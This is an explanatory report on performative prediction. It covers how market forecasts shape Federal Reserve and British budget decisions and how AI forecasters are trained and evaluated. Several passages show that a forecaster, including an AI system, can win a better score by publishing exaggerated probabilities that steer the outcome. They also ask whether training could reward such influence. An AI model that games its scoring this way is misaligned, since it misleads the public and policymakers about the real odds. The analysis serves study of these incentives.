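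### How bond prices change a British budget

In Britain, market prices affect policy partly through a published calculation. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, judges whether the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, is on course to meet the fiscal rules. The main rule in 2026 requires day-to-day spending to be no higher than revenue in the financial year 2029–30. The forecast surplus in that year is the chancellor's "headroom", the amount by which spending could rise or taxes could fall without breaking the rule.

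Interest on government debt counts as day-to-day spending. To project it, the OBR averages several days of market-implied paths for Bank Rate and for yields on gilts (British government bonds). It applies these rates to new borrowing and to maturing gilts that the government has to replace, which average £184 billion a year. The result depends on what traders expect, as does a central bank's inflation projection based on market rates.

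The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) put headroom at £15 billion for the budget of 28 October 2026, down from £23.6 billion in March, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). The OBR's tables show that higher expected Bank Rate and gilt yields added £10.8 billion to debt interest in 2029–30, more than the fall in headroom. The OBR expects annual debt interest to grow from £109 billion in 2025–26 to £160 billion in 2031–32.

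A rise of one percentage point in both Bank Rate expectations and gilt yields would add about £16 billion to annual borrowing in the medium term, so a rise of roughly 0.94 points would eliminate the chancellor's headroom. The headroom also depends on which days' market prices the OBR uses. The OBR based its economic forecast on prices from the ten working days to 19 August, but took interest rates for its fiscal forecast from the five working days to 15 September, when expected rates were about a quarter of a point higher. By the OBR's rule of thumb, using the August prices throughout would have given the chancellor around £4 billion more headroom.

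Outsiders may not know the dates in advance. In *The Week Ahead*, RSM UK expected the window to end on 23 September, based on earlier timetables. Borrowing costs kept rising after the OBR closed its forecast. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that rates at their recent peak would add about £2 billion to debt interest, as reported in ABC Money's *Debt interest bill set to reach £160bn as gilt yields rise* (2026). The October assessment did not include that increase.

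Market forecasts therefore partly determine how a question about the OBR's announced headroom resolves, because the OBR uses them to calculate it. They may also affect the chancellor's decisions. RSM UK thought that gilt yields included a sizeable risk premium, partly because investors expected more government spending over the next few years. That expectation raises yields, which reduces headroom and leaves less room for the spending investors expected. If investors expect restraint instead, lower yields increase headroom and leave more room to spend.

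This probably explains only part of what happened in 2026. Yields rose in every G7 country after March, and the OBR found that Britain's increase was within the range of the others. The chancellor, John Healey, chose to absorb much of the loss, telling Parliament, "That is what a buffer is for." His measures raised borrowing by £8 billion in 2026–27 but lowered it by £4 billion in 2029–30, the year the rule applies to, before counting their indirect effects. He may have planned around the rule, but he might have wanted the same mix of early spending and later tax rises anyway.

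In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts, financed by borrowing, without publishing an OBR assessment. Gilt yields rose sharply within days, and the Bank of England had to buy gilts to steady the market. By mid-October the government had abandoned most of the tax cuts. As in April 2025, investors who expected a policy to continue helped to end it. Forced sales by pension funds made the rise in yields worse, so part of the pressure on the government was unrelated to anyone's view of its budget.

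### Timing decisions around an outside forecast

In 2026 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, timed its budget decisions around the OBR's "pre-measures" forecast, which shows the economy and public finances before any new budget decisions. The Treasury asked for a longer gap than usual between the pre-measures economic forecast and the budget, to give itself more time to decide after receiving the final figures. It received them on 18 September, sent the OBR an initial package of measures a week later, and submitted its last decisions on 20 October.

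Because of the extra time, the interest rates in the fiscal forecast were six weeks old by budget day. A forecaster predicting the chancellor's measures should start from the rates in the OBR's window, even if more recent prices are a better guide to what the government will pay.

The OBR's forecast comes from one official body, whereas a consensus averages the views of many forecasters. Private estimates of headroom had no formal role in the rule. Capital Economics predicted £16 billion, close to the OBR's £15 billion, while KPMG had estimated as little as £12 billion in September. Analysts can closely anticipate the OBR's figure by repeating its arithmetic with public prices. However, the OBR bases its outlook for the world economy on the International Monetary Fund's.

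### Who watches which forecast

The evidence is strongest for the British budget, where the OBR publishes both its assumptions and their effect on borrowing. The evidence for tariffs rests mainly on Trump's remarks on the day of the pause, which he later contradicted. The table shows which way each forecast would push if the policymaker responds to it.

| Policymaker | Forecast | Route | Direction |
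|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Market-implied chance of a rate change | Dislike of surprises; market rates fall if expected rises never come | Usually towards the forecast, but away from it when expected rises make an immediate one less urgent |
| US president, on tariffs | Investors' belief that a tariff will last or be withdrawn | Falling share and bond prices raise the cost of continuing | Away from the forecast |
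| UK chancellor, on total spending and tax | Market-implied Bank Rate and gilt yields | OBR's debt-interest projection and the fiscal rules | Towards tighter budgets when expected rates rise; away from the forecast if investors expect more borrowing |
| UK Treasury, on the timing of decisions | OBR's pre-measures forecast | Agreed timetable before the budget | Towards deciding after the forecast arrives; no fixed effect on the measures |

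## Calculating the forecast's share in the outcome

A published forecast moves a decision more when the policymaker reacts to it more strongly. A small model of a rate decision can express the strength of that reaction as a number. The model shows how much of a given probability results from publishing the forecast, and why a forecaster whose numbers are public can improve its score by exaggerating.

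### A committee that pays for surprises

Suppose a committee must either raise its rate or hold it. Let *x* be the benefit of raising, judged on the economy alone, which is negative if holding would be better. The committee knows *x* and outsiders don't. Let *p* be the published chance of a rise and *c* the cost to the committee of a complete surprise. A rise then costs *c*(1 − *p*) and a hold costs *cp*, in the same proportions as the jumps in long-term rates in the earlier bond-market example. The committee raises if

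*x* − *c*(1 − *p*) > −*cp*, which simplifies to *x* > *c*(1 − 2*p*).

If the published chance of a rate rise is 85 percent, the committee raises rates unless the economic case for holding is worth more than 0.7*c*. If the chance is 35 percent, it raises rates only if the economic case for raising is worth more than 0.3*c*.

Outsiders' beliefs about *x* follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of a rise, as a function of the published chance, is then

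*F*(*p*) = Φ((μ − *c*(1 − 2*p*)) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. This function is the committee's response curve. Only the ratios μ/σ and *c*/σ matter, so nobody has to measure the committee's satisfaction in any particular unit.

In case A, the committee mildly dislikes surprises, with μ = 0.25σ and *c* = 0.5σ, so the response curve becomes Φ(*p* − 0.25). If the committee didn't mind surprises, the chance of a rise would be Φ(0.25), or 60 percent, regardless of the published forecast. But if someone publishes 60 percent, the actual chance in case A is 64 percent, so a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly but ignored the committee's dislike of surprises would forecast slightly too low a chance.

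A forecast of 66 percent is self-consistent, meaning that it is correct after publication, because Φ(0.66 − 0.25) is also 0.66. Publishing it makes a rise 6 percentage points more likely than it would be if the committee ignored markets. If the published figure had been 35 percent, the chance of a rise would have been 54 percent, 12 points lower than with the 66 percent forecast. Near the self-consistent forecast, raising the published number by 10 points raises the true chance by nearly 4 points.

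The same dislike of surprises matters more when outsiders know more. Suppose that news halves σ but leaves μ and *c* unchanged. A committee that ignored markets would now have a 69 percent chance of raising rates, and the self-consistent forecast becomes 90 percent. The forecast's contribution has grown from 6 points to 21 because the dislike of surprises can change only close decisions, and more of the possible values of *x* now make the decision close.

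### When several forecasts would come true

In case B the economic case is evenly balanced (μ = 0) and the committee strongly dislikes surprises (*c* = 2σ). The response curve is Φ(4*p* − 2), and forecasts of about 3, 50 and 97 percent are all self-consistent. The economy and the committee's preferences are the same in all three.

The middle forecast is unstable. If someone publishes 55 percent, the true chance becomes 58. Correcting the forecast to 58 makes the true chance 62, and further corrections lead to 69, 78, 87 and eventually 97. Starting from 45 percent, the same process ends at 3. Errors grow near 50 percent, where a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by 1.6 points, and shrink near the two outer forecasts, where it moves the chance by less than 0.3 points. In this model there can be more than one self-consistent forecast only if *c* exceeds about 1.25σ.

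*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example about a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. Here too, small errors around the 60 percent forecast grow.

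In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, and the vertical axis shows the outcome it produces. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. There may be several correct forecasts, and some may be worse for the public than others.

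### How much of an 85 percent price could be influence

The calculation can also run backwards. Suppose markets put the chance of a rise at 85 percent just before a meeting, and this forecast is self-consistent. Each strength of dislike then implies a value of μ, from which one can calculate the chance of a rise under other published forecasts.

| Cost of a complete surprise (*c*) | Chance of a rise if the published forecast were 50% | Chance if it were 35% |
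|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5σ | 75% | 70% |
| 1σ | 63% | 51% |
| 2σ | 36% | 17% |

The hypothetical market-following committee from the opening section has a *c* of about 0.9σ. In the last row, a forecast of about 1 percent would also have been self-consistent, so the committee might never have raised rates if traders had started from a different belief.

All four committees raise rates 85 percent of the time, so calculating the forecast's share in the outcome requires finding *c* without relying on the match between prices and decisions.

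### The reward for overstating

With *F* as the chance that the forecast produces, the expected Brier score from the opening section becomes

(*p* − *F*)² + *F*(1 − *F*).

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the second term, the event's own uncertainty, to explain why a forecaster may gain by influencing the outcome. The table shows the effect in case A for the forecaster whose number the committee sees. Lower scores are better.

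| Published chance | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 54% | 0.284 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 64% | 0.233 |
| 66% | 66% | 0.225 |
| 75% | 69% | 0.217 |
| 83% | 72% | 0.214 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.216 |
| 100% | 77% | 0.227 |

The honest forecast of 66 percent scores 0.225. Publishing 83 percent gets a better score, 0.214, although the event then happens only 72 percent of the time. Even a forecast of 100 percent scores almost as well as the honest one, though it is wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

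Starting from 66 percent, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the squared error, because the square of a small number is tiny. But it lowers the event's uncertainty by an amount roughly proportional to the exaggeration. Exaggerating therefore pays at first, and it stops paying when

*p* − *F* = slope × (*p* − 0.5),

where the slope is the change in the true chance for each point added to the forecast. In case A the slope at 83 percent is 0.34, and 0.34 × 0.33 gives the 11-point exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same product as an upper limit on the error of a best-scoring forecast under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score.

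Below 50 percent, the forecaster gains by understating the chance of a rise. At exactly 50, a small change gains nothing. The temptation is much greater in case B, where an honest 50 percent scores 0.25 and an honest 97 percent scores about 0.03. Complete certainty in either direction scores best there, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one committee decision over the other.

The incentive reverses when the policymaker moves away from the forecast. In the earlier tariff example with a possible court ruling, the chance of a retreat was 0.3 + 0.7(1 − *p*), and the honest forecast was 59 percent. A forecaster who influences that decision would score better by sounding a little less sure, because the best-scoring forecast is 56 percent, which makes the true chance 61 percent.

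Other common scores have the same flaw. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, the best published forecast in case A is about 78 percent, but the event then happens 70 percent of the time. A score is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises it when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such score, a dishonest forecast is best under some response curves. For smooth response curves drawn at random under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it produces, unless it is 0 or 100 percent. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, counting the errors on all five outcomes together.

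An earlier model by Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gave a similar result for yes-or-no forecasts.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers study such effects under the name performative prediction. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something as well as describing it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field and distinguished two standards for a good forecast. A *stable* forecast scores best on the outcomes that it produces. An *optimal* forecast scores best when each candidate is judged on the outcomes that it would itself produce. In case A, 66 percent is stable and 83 percent is optimal.

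Their own example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simple version, the chance of heads is 0.5 + *a* + *bt* when the forecast is 0.5 + *t*. The stable forecast has *t* = *a*/(1 − *b*), and the optimal one has *t* = *a*/(1 − 2*b*). The tangent to the case A response curve at 66 percent has *a* of about 0.10 and *b* of about 0.37, which gives an optimal forecast of 88 percent. The real optimum in case A is lower because the response curve flattens as the chance rises.

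Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any improvement in a score into "learning" and "steering". In case A, someone who moves their forecast from 66 to 83 percent learns nothing, so the whole improvement comes from steering. If the true chance stayed at 66 percent, the score would worsen from 0.225 to 0.254. The higher chance of a rise improves it by 0.040, to 0.214.

A forecaster can reach the stable forecast without knowing the response curve, by repeatedly publishing the last observed frequency. In case A, forecasts that start at 60 percent move to 64, then 65 and then 66. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved. For a single yes-or-no forecast, it is enough that the response curve's slope is below 1 everywhere. Finding the optimal forecast is harder, because outcomes under one published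 forecast don't show what another would have produced.

For the Fed, even one round of retraining would be slow. Measuring a frequency of about 65 percent with a standard error of 3 points takes around 250 comparable meetings, or more than 30 years. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining also leaves the forecaster publishing a faulty model in the meantime.

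A forecast is stable in the technical sense when its outcomes give no reason to change it. In case B, a forecast of 50 percent is stable, yet any small error leads away from it. A stable forecast may also score badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the gap between the scores of the stable and optimal forecasts can be arbitrarily large.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows both the power and the weakness of stable forecasts. An efficient procedure can find forecasts as well calibrated as one wants, even if outcomes jump suddenly with the forecast, though it may have to choose among several forecasts at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also defines stability for such random mixtures.

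In Perdomo's example, the true chance of the event is 1 percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and 1 point below it when the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a number just above it is right on average. This forecaster scores 0.25, the worst possible result here. Forecasting 0 or 100 percent would score 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen.

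Perdomo takes this as a reason to want forecasters to steer outcomes well. That conclusion is much less attractive for a rate decision. A forecaster that made the Fed more predictable by pushing it into raising rates would score better but would not serve the public, and someone reading its 83 percent forecast would have a worse idea of the odds than someone reading an honest forecast of 66 percent.

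### Scoring without the reward

Several researchers have looked for scores that don't reward forecasters for influencing the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probability of the outcome once the forecast is made. This works only if that probability doesn't change too steeply with the forecast. Such scores also make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. A human expert could be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no score can achieve the same result with three or more outcomes, so the solution wouldn't cover a question that lists a hold, a quarter-point rise and a half-point rise.

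Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the squared error between the forecast and the event's true probability, leaving out the event's own uncertainty. The scorer has to estimate the true probability from repeated outcomes. If a forecaster published 83 percent before 20 comparable meetings and the committee raised at 14 of them, the observed frequency is 0.70 and the raw squared error is 0.0169. Random variation contributes about 0.70 × 0.30 / 19 = 0.0111, so the estimated error is 0.0058. On average, forecasters score best by reporting honestly. But the method can't be used on a single meeting, and anyone who pools meetings has to assume that their circumstances were the same.

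A forecaster can also make two conditional forecasts of next year's inflation, one assuming the committee raises rates and one assuming it holds them. If the forecasts affect inflation only through the committee's decision, both can be correct whatever the committee does. This doesn't help with forecasting the decision itself, because the condition and the answer would be the same.

A forecaster can gain by manipulating even conditional forecasts. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The first succeeds 50 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision-maker takes the second instead, so the false claim is never tested. The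 second action's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by making forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. In toy experiments, this training improved accuracy and could eliminate manipulation that the system had already learned. The same reasoning applies to case A if the committee sees the average of two forecasts and each forecaster earns their own score minus the other's. Making a rise more certain then no longer favours either forecaster, and both do best by publishing 66 percent.

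### One forecaster among many

So far, the committee has seen only one forecast. Morgenstern recognised that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues model this with a public forecast that is a weighted average of many people's predictions. For a forecaster with a share *w* of the weight, the original slope is multiplied by *w*, and the limit on the best-scoring exaggeration shrinks accordingly.

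In case A, suppose everyone else predicts 66 percent. A forecaster with a tenth of the weight does best by exaggerating by about 0.6 percentage points. One with a hundredth of the weight does best by exaggerating by 0.06 points. If this smaller forecaster raises its forecast by 10 points, the true chance changes by less than 0.04 points. Its effect on the outcome is negligible, so it does best by reporting almost exactly what it believes.

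A forecaster without influence still has to account for the influence of other forecasts, treating the committee's reaction to market prices like any other fact about the committee. If markets have settled on 80 percent in case A, the true chance is 71 percent. The small forecaster should therefore say 71 percent, rather than the market's 80 or the 60 that the economy alone would justify.

Many small forecasters are harmless together only if their errors don't coincide. If a thousand copies of one AI system all publish the same number, or traders all follow them, the copies together have the influence of one large forecaster.

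### What traders and hints would change

Deep futures markets make deliberate exaggeration expensive. If someone pushed the price of a rise to 83 cents in case A, the contract would be worth 72 cents on average, so other traders would sell until the price fell to 66. To hold it at 83, that person would have to buy from all of them at an expected loss of 11 cents per contract. In case B, traders seeking profit would push the price away from the middle. At a price of 55 cents, a contract would be worth 58, so they would buy until the price reached about 97.

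The argument depends on traders knowing the response curve. If they all wrongly believed that the committee ignored markets, they would trade at 60 cents in case A, and they would discover the mistake only from a long record of outcomes.

Private hints are probably the most important omission for the Fed. If the committee could always tell markets about *x* before it voted, it would no longer have to choose between the right decision and the expected one. In case A it would raise whenever *x* was positive, which is 60 percent of the time, and the price before each vote would be close to 0 or 100. Hints would make forecasts look almost perfect while removing their influence on the decision. Karagedikli and Kuttner find that expectations have become more stable between meetings and attribute this to greater transparency. This is consistent with a committee that tells markets much in advance.

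The model also treats the committee as one person, although a price might sway only a few of the twelve votes. It assigns the same penalty to a surprise whether the expectation came from the Fed's own statements or from a rumour, an assumption that is inconsistent with Vissing-Jorgensen's account of the Fed. It also assumes that the committee learns nothing about the economy from prices. If the committee did, a higher price could change its view of *x*, and forecasts would have influence even if *c* were zero.

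### Evidence that would fix the cost of surprise

The record of expected decisions can look like evidence of a large *c*. Two days before the December 2025 meeting, with markets pricing in a cut of 23 basis points, State Street's *An unprecedented Fed pass* (2025) observed that since 1994 the Fed had never held rates when markets expected such a large move. The Fed did cut. If the only possibilities were a hold and a quarter-point cut, the market price implied a 92 percent chance of a cut.

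But accurate traders would produce much the same record even if *c* were zero. If there had been 100 such meetings with an average priced chance of 98 percent, the Fed would have had about a 13 percent chance of doing what was priced every time, even if no member had looked at a price. A large *c* doesn't mean fewer surprises either, because self-consistent prices already include its effect.

The slope of the response curve would reveal *c*, but measuring that slope requires accidental price moves, which are hard to find. Near even odds, the slope is about 0.8*c*/σ. The earlier calculation of how many meetings a real test would take was based on half of an accidental price move passing through to the decision, which implies a *c* of roughly 0.63σ.

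Ordinary price moves can't be used to calculate a forecast's share in the outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which explains when a market price can help bring about the outcome it predicts, uses two examples from 2024. The implied chance of a Fed cut in June fell from roughly 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day after a high inflation figure, and the chance of a half-point cut later rose sharply from 28 to 49 percent after weak labour data. In both cases, the news changed the case for a cut as well as the price.

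The week before the July 2026 meeting had the same defect. According to Axios' *The "no surprises" Fed is in doubt* (2026), the chance of a rate rise went from 16 to 34 percent after hostilities in the Persian Gulf flared up again and oil prices rose. In the model, the economic case needed for a rise fell from 0.68*c* to 0.32*c*, but higher oil prices also changed *x*. The three members who voted for a rise at those odds either saw a strong case or cared little about surprises, and we can't tell which from their votes.

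Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which past data can reveal how an outcome responds to a forecast. Researchers need a record of the forecasts as well as the outcomes, and it helps if the forecasts contained some deliberate randomness. The guarantees fail if the forecasts are a smooth, fixed function of the same data that drive the outcome, and a futures price resembles such a forecast. Nobody will randomise the odds shown to the FOMC, but researchers could study briefings that accidentally contained an old or mistaken price.

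Members could also supply evidence. If a voter told a meeting that she would have supported a rise at even odds, but not at 35 percent, that would place her *x* between 0 and 0.3*c*. Enough such remarks in the transcripts would at least let readers distinguish a committee like case A from one like case B.

Any estimate of *c* would apply only to the days before a decision. CME Group's *Fed Rate Hikes Expectations and Reality* examined four tightening cycles, starting with the one that began in 1994, and found that fed funds futures substantially underestimated the number of rises in all of them. In January 1994, investors expected rates to go from 3 percent to about 4.25 percent by March 1995, but the Fed raised them to 6 percent. Prices more than a year ahead plainly didn't hold the Fed back, so a *c* estimated from last-minute prices would greatly overstate the influence of a forecast made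 that early.

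## Training and testing AI forecasters on policy questions

An AI forecaster trained on past rate decisions learns from the same prices and votes that make it hard to measure how much market expectations influence those decisions. It can predict the decisions well either by understanding the economy and the committee or by finding out what traders expect, and a developer can't tell which from its score alone. The developer also has to consider whether the AI's own forecasts could have changed any of the decisions it trains on.

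### From a resolved question to a reward

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that already had answers. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and collected news headlines from before that date. Their language model, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, reads the question and the headlines, reasons in writing and gives a probability.

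The reward is the negative Brier score. An answer without a usable probability earns −1, the worst possible reward. The model sees the questions in date order and each one only once, because repeated exposure led it to learn the outcomes themselves. A second run added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

They tested the model on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They also used another language model to find test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date, and dropped those questions.

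Many AI forecasters use a training method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, which distorts probabilities. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the distortion. By its formula, if a rate rise has an 80 percent chance and the model's attempts cluster closely around 80, the usual version pulls the forecast towards 94 percent, and the pull continues as the forecast rises.

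Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the usual version, 39.3 percent of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9 percent when they left out the division. An AI forecaster may therefore exaggerate the chance of a rate rise just because its training method is flawed, so the exaggeration isn't evidence that training has rewarded it for influencing the Fed.

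### How a rate decision enters a question set

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets the model gather its own evidence. The model can search the web up to three times per question, read pages and retrieve economic data, all with a cutoff at the forecast date. Filters block prediction-market sites and remove material from after that date. The model makes eight attempts at each of about 2,100 Polymarket questions, and each attempt earns a reward based on its Brier score.

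Polymarket lists questions on Fed meetings, so rate decisions can enter both of these question sets. In this format, a training example made from the December 2026 meeting would look like this:

- Question: Will the Federal Reserve raise the upper end of its target range at its meeting of 8–9 December 2026?
- Forecast date: 10 November 2026.
- Evidence: news and data published by the end of that day.
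- Outcome: 1 if the committee raises the range, 0 if it doesn't.

Afifi and colleagues keep a question only if its market probability was between 10 and 90 percent on the forecast date, 7 to 90 days before it resolved. If Polymarket's prices were close to those reported elsewhere, the December question would qualify on 9 November, at about 85 percent, but not on 2 December, at about 98 percent. The rule removes questions that are too easy, but it also removes near-certain decisions, where expectations would most strongly influence a committee that dislikes surprises.

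Ye and colleagues ask about the same event on several dates and score each forecast against the final result, which turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 tasks. A developer could similarly get several training examples from one meeting by asking about the December decision in late October, after the November minutes and again in early December. This would teach the model to respond to news, but because all the forecasts would share one outcome, they would provide little more information about the committee than a single forecast does.

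Other question sets are less suited to testing forecasts of rate decisions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models write about 52,000 questions from news articles and removed those with numeric answers. That filter would remove a question such as "What will the upper end of the Fed's target range be?" ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, had 6,402 questions in the version tabulated by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Just over half came from a database of armed conflicts and only 166 from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's collection of economic data. A good average on such a test is weak evidence of skill at predicting central banks.

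### Testing on decisions that have already happened

Language models that read central-bank statements for forecasters can easily remember past rate decisions, a problem that *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines. Most models in use were trained on text written after the period being forecast, so a model given an FOMC statement from 2021 may "predict" the inflation that followed because its training text described it. Comparing forecasts made with and without the suspect model rarely shows whether this has happened, because economic data contain too few observations.

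A developer can use only decisions made after the model's training data end, but the cutoff dates that companies state are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of Joe Biden's mid-November meeting with Xi Jinping. It might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They consider a model's release date a safer cutoff.

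The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. If a developer collects only questions that have resolved by the end of 2026, "Will the Fed raise rates before 2028?" can be included only if the answer is yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled the set.

Questions about interest rates in the same year are also closely related. A forecaster who assumed in April 2026 that inflation would stay high would have looked skilful on many of that year's questions because of one correct guess. Paleka and colleagues warn that a bold forecaster can top a ranking this way and recommend testing over several separate periods.

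### How good AI forecasters are by late 2026

The table gives average Brier scores. The two studies use different questions, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

| Test | AI forecasters | Market price | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, best model | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.250 |
| Afifi and colleagues, trained model, price hidden | 0.254 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| Afifi and colleagues, all models, price available | 0.186–0.215 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

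Turtel and colleagues' best model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, but was well behind the market. Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model finished ahead of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. On 265 questions, a lead of 0.002 could easily be luck. Without the market price, all five models scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. The questions were hard by design, and newer models were available by then, but the result is a reason to be cautious about claims about AI forecasting.

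AI systems look stronger in forecasting tournaments. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that in autumn 2025 its system beat the combined forecast of the participants in the Metaculus Cup, a major competition, and most of the professional forecasters. That system used ordinary commercial models. Mantic later trained an open model on about 10,000 resolved questions, which raised its score on a Metaculus test from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best commercial models in the comparison. On that scale, always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

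AI forecasters can therefore compete with good human forecasters on a broad mix of questions, but these studies give little reason to think that AI forecasters reliably beat an active market. The prices of fed funds futures, which professionals trade heavily, are probably among the hardest to beat.

### Learning to copy the price

When Afifi and colleagues let models look up the market price, every model's forecasts moved towards it. Hiding the price worsened the commercial models' average scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest gain they measured from training. A developer could therefore reverse a ranking of two AI systems by showing the price to only one.

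Models with access to the price don't always copy it. The trained model could have looked up the odds that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, but it did not. It forecast a 20 percent chance, and no such meeting took place.

For rate decisions, hiding the market price from a model takes much more than blocking a few websites. Ordinary news stories about the Fed usually report the odds, and a model that can retrieve bond yields can work out roughly what traders expect even without the news. Deleting every reference to expectations would also remove evidence about the committee, including one of the reasons Waller gave for supporting a December rise.

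Copying the market price is fine if the aim is an accurate probability. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) deliberately gives a language model the market's probability and asks it only to revise that figure using other evidence. But a developer who wants to know whether the model understands monetary policy learns almost nothing from a copied forecast, even if it scores well. Copying prices could make a model's forecasts more accurate even if the Fed ignored markets, because prices summarise what many informed people know.

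### Knowing expectations instead of the economy

If expectations do influence the committee, forecasters who know them score better for a different reason. In the earlier example, an accident pushes the market price to 60 percent, although the economic case alone would give a 40 percent chance of a rise. A forecaster who knows only the economics says 40 percent, and one who copies the price says 60 percent.

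| Weight the committee gives to the market | True chance of a rise | Expected Brier score of the economist | Expected Brier score of the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The economist forecasts better than the copier when the committee ignores markets, but worse when it follows them completely, even though the market price is wrong about the economy. When the committee gives markets a weight of one half, the best forecast is 50 percent, which neither of them gives.

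In every row, the score favours whoever is closer to the true chance of a rise, as it should. A model that has learned how much the committee cares about markets is useful to someone who wants a probability for the December meeting. The same training is less suitable for a system meant to advise a central bank on what rate the economy needs, because the system could repeat the market's opinion to the Fed as economic advice.

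A developer can look for this problem by also testing the model on inflation and employment figures. Inflation and employment depend on expectations too, but a forecast made a few days before the figures are published can't change what happened in the previous month. Mantic says it is training models on economic indicators. If a model predicts rate decisions well but inflation badly, its skill probably comes from interpreting signals from the committee or the market.

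### When training rewards influence

Training can reward a forecaster for influencing a decision only if the forecast reaches the policymaker, directly or through traders, before the decision is made, and the outcome is then used in training.

Past questions fail the first condition. A model trained in 2027 on the December 2026 decision may forecast 60 percent in one attempt and 95 percent in another, but the committee had voted before either attempt. Training will favour the attempt closer to the outcome, though neither could have affected it. In their analysis of GRPO, Ye and colleagues formally assume that, given the evidence the model has found, its reports are independent of the outcome. A published forecast that influenced the Fed's decision would break that assumption.

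Past decisions may still reflect the influence of other forecasts. If an earlier AI system published odds that swayed the committee, a later model could learn that the committee tends to follow those odds.

Live training comes closer to meeting both conditions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes forecasts at eight each evening about events due the next day. It stores the forecasts, collects the answers the following evening and uses them to update the model. On average, the system discarded about 36 percent of questions because their answers were not available in time.

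A stored forecast influences nobody unless someone publishes it or trades on it. The one-day horizon also leaves little time for influence, since an FOMC meeting has normally begun by the evening before its decision. The model could easily copy market forecasts, however, because Han and colleagues did not exclude prediction-market sites from its searches.

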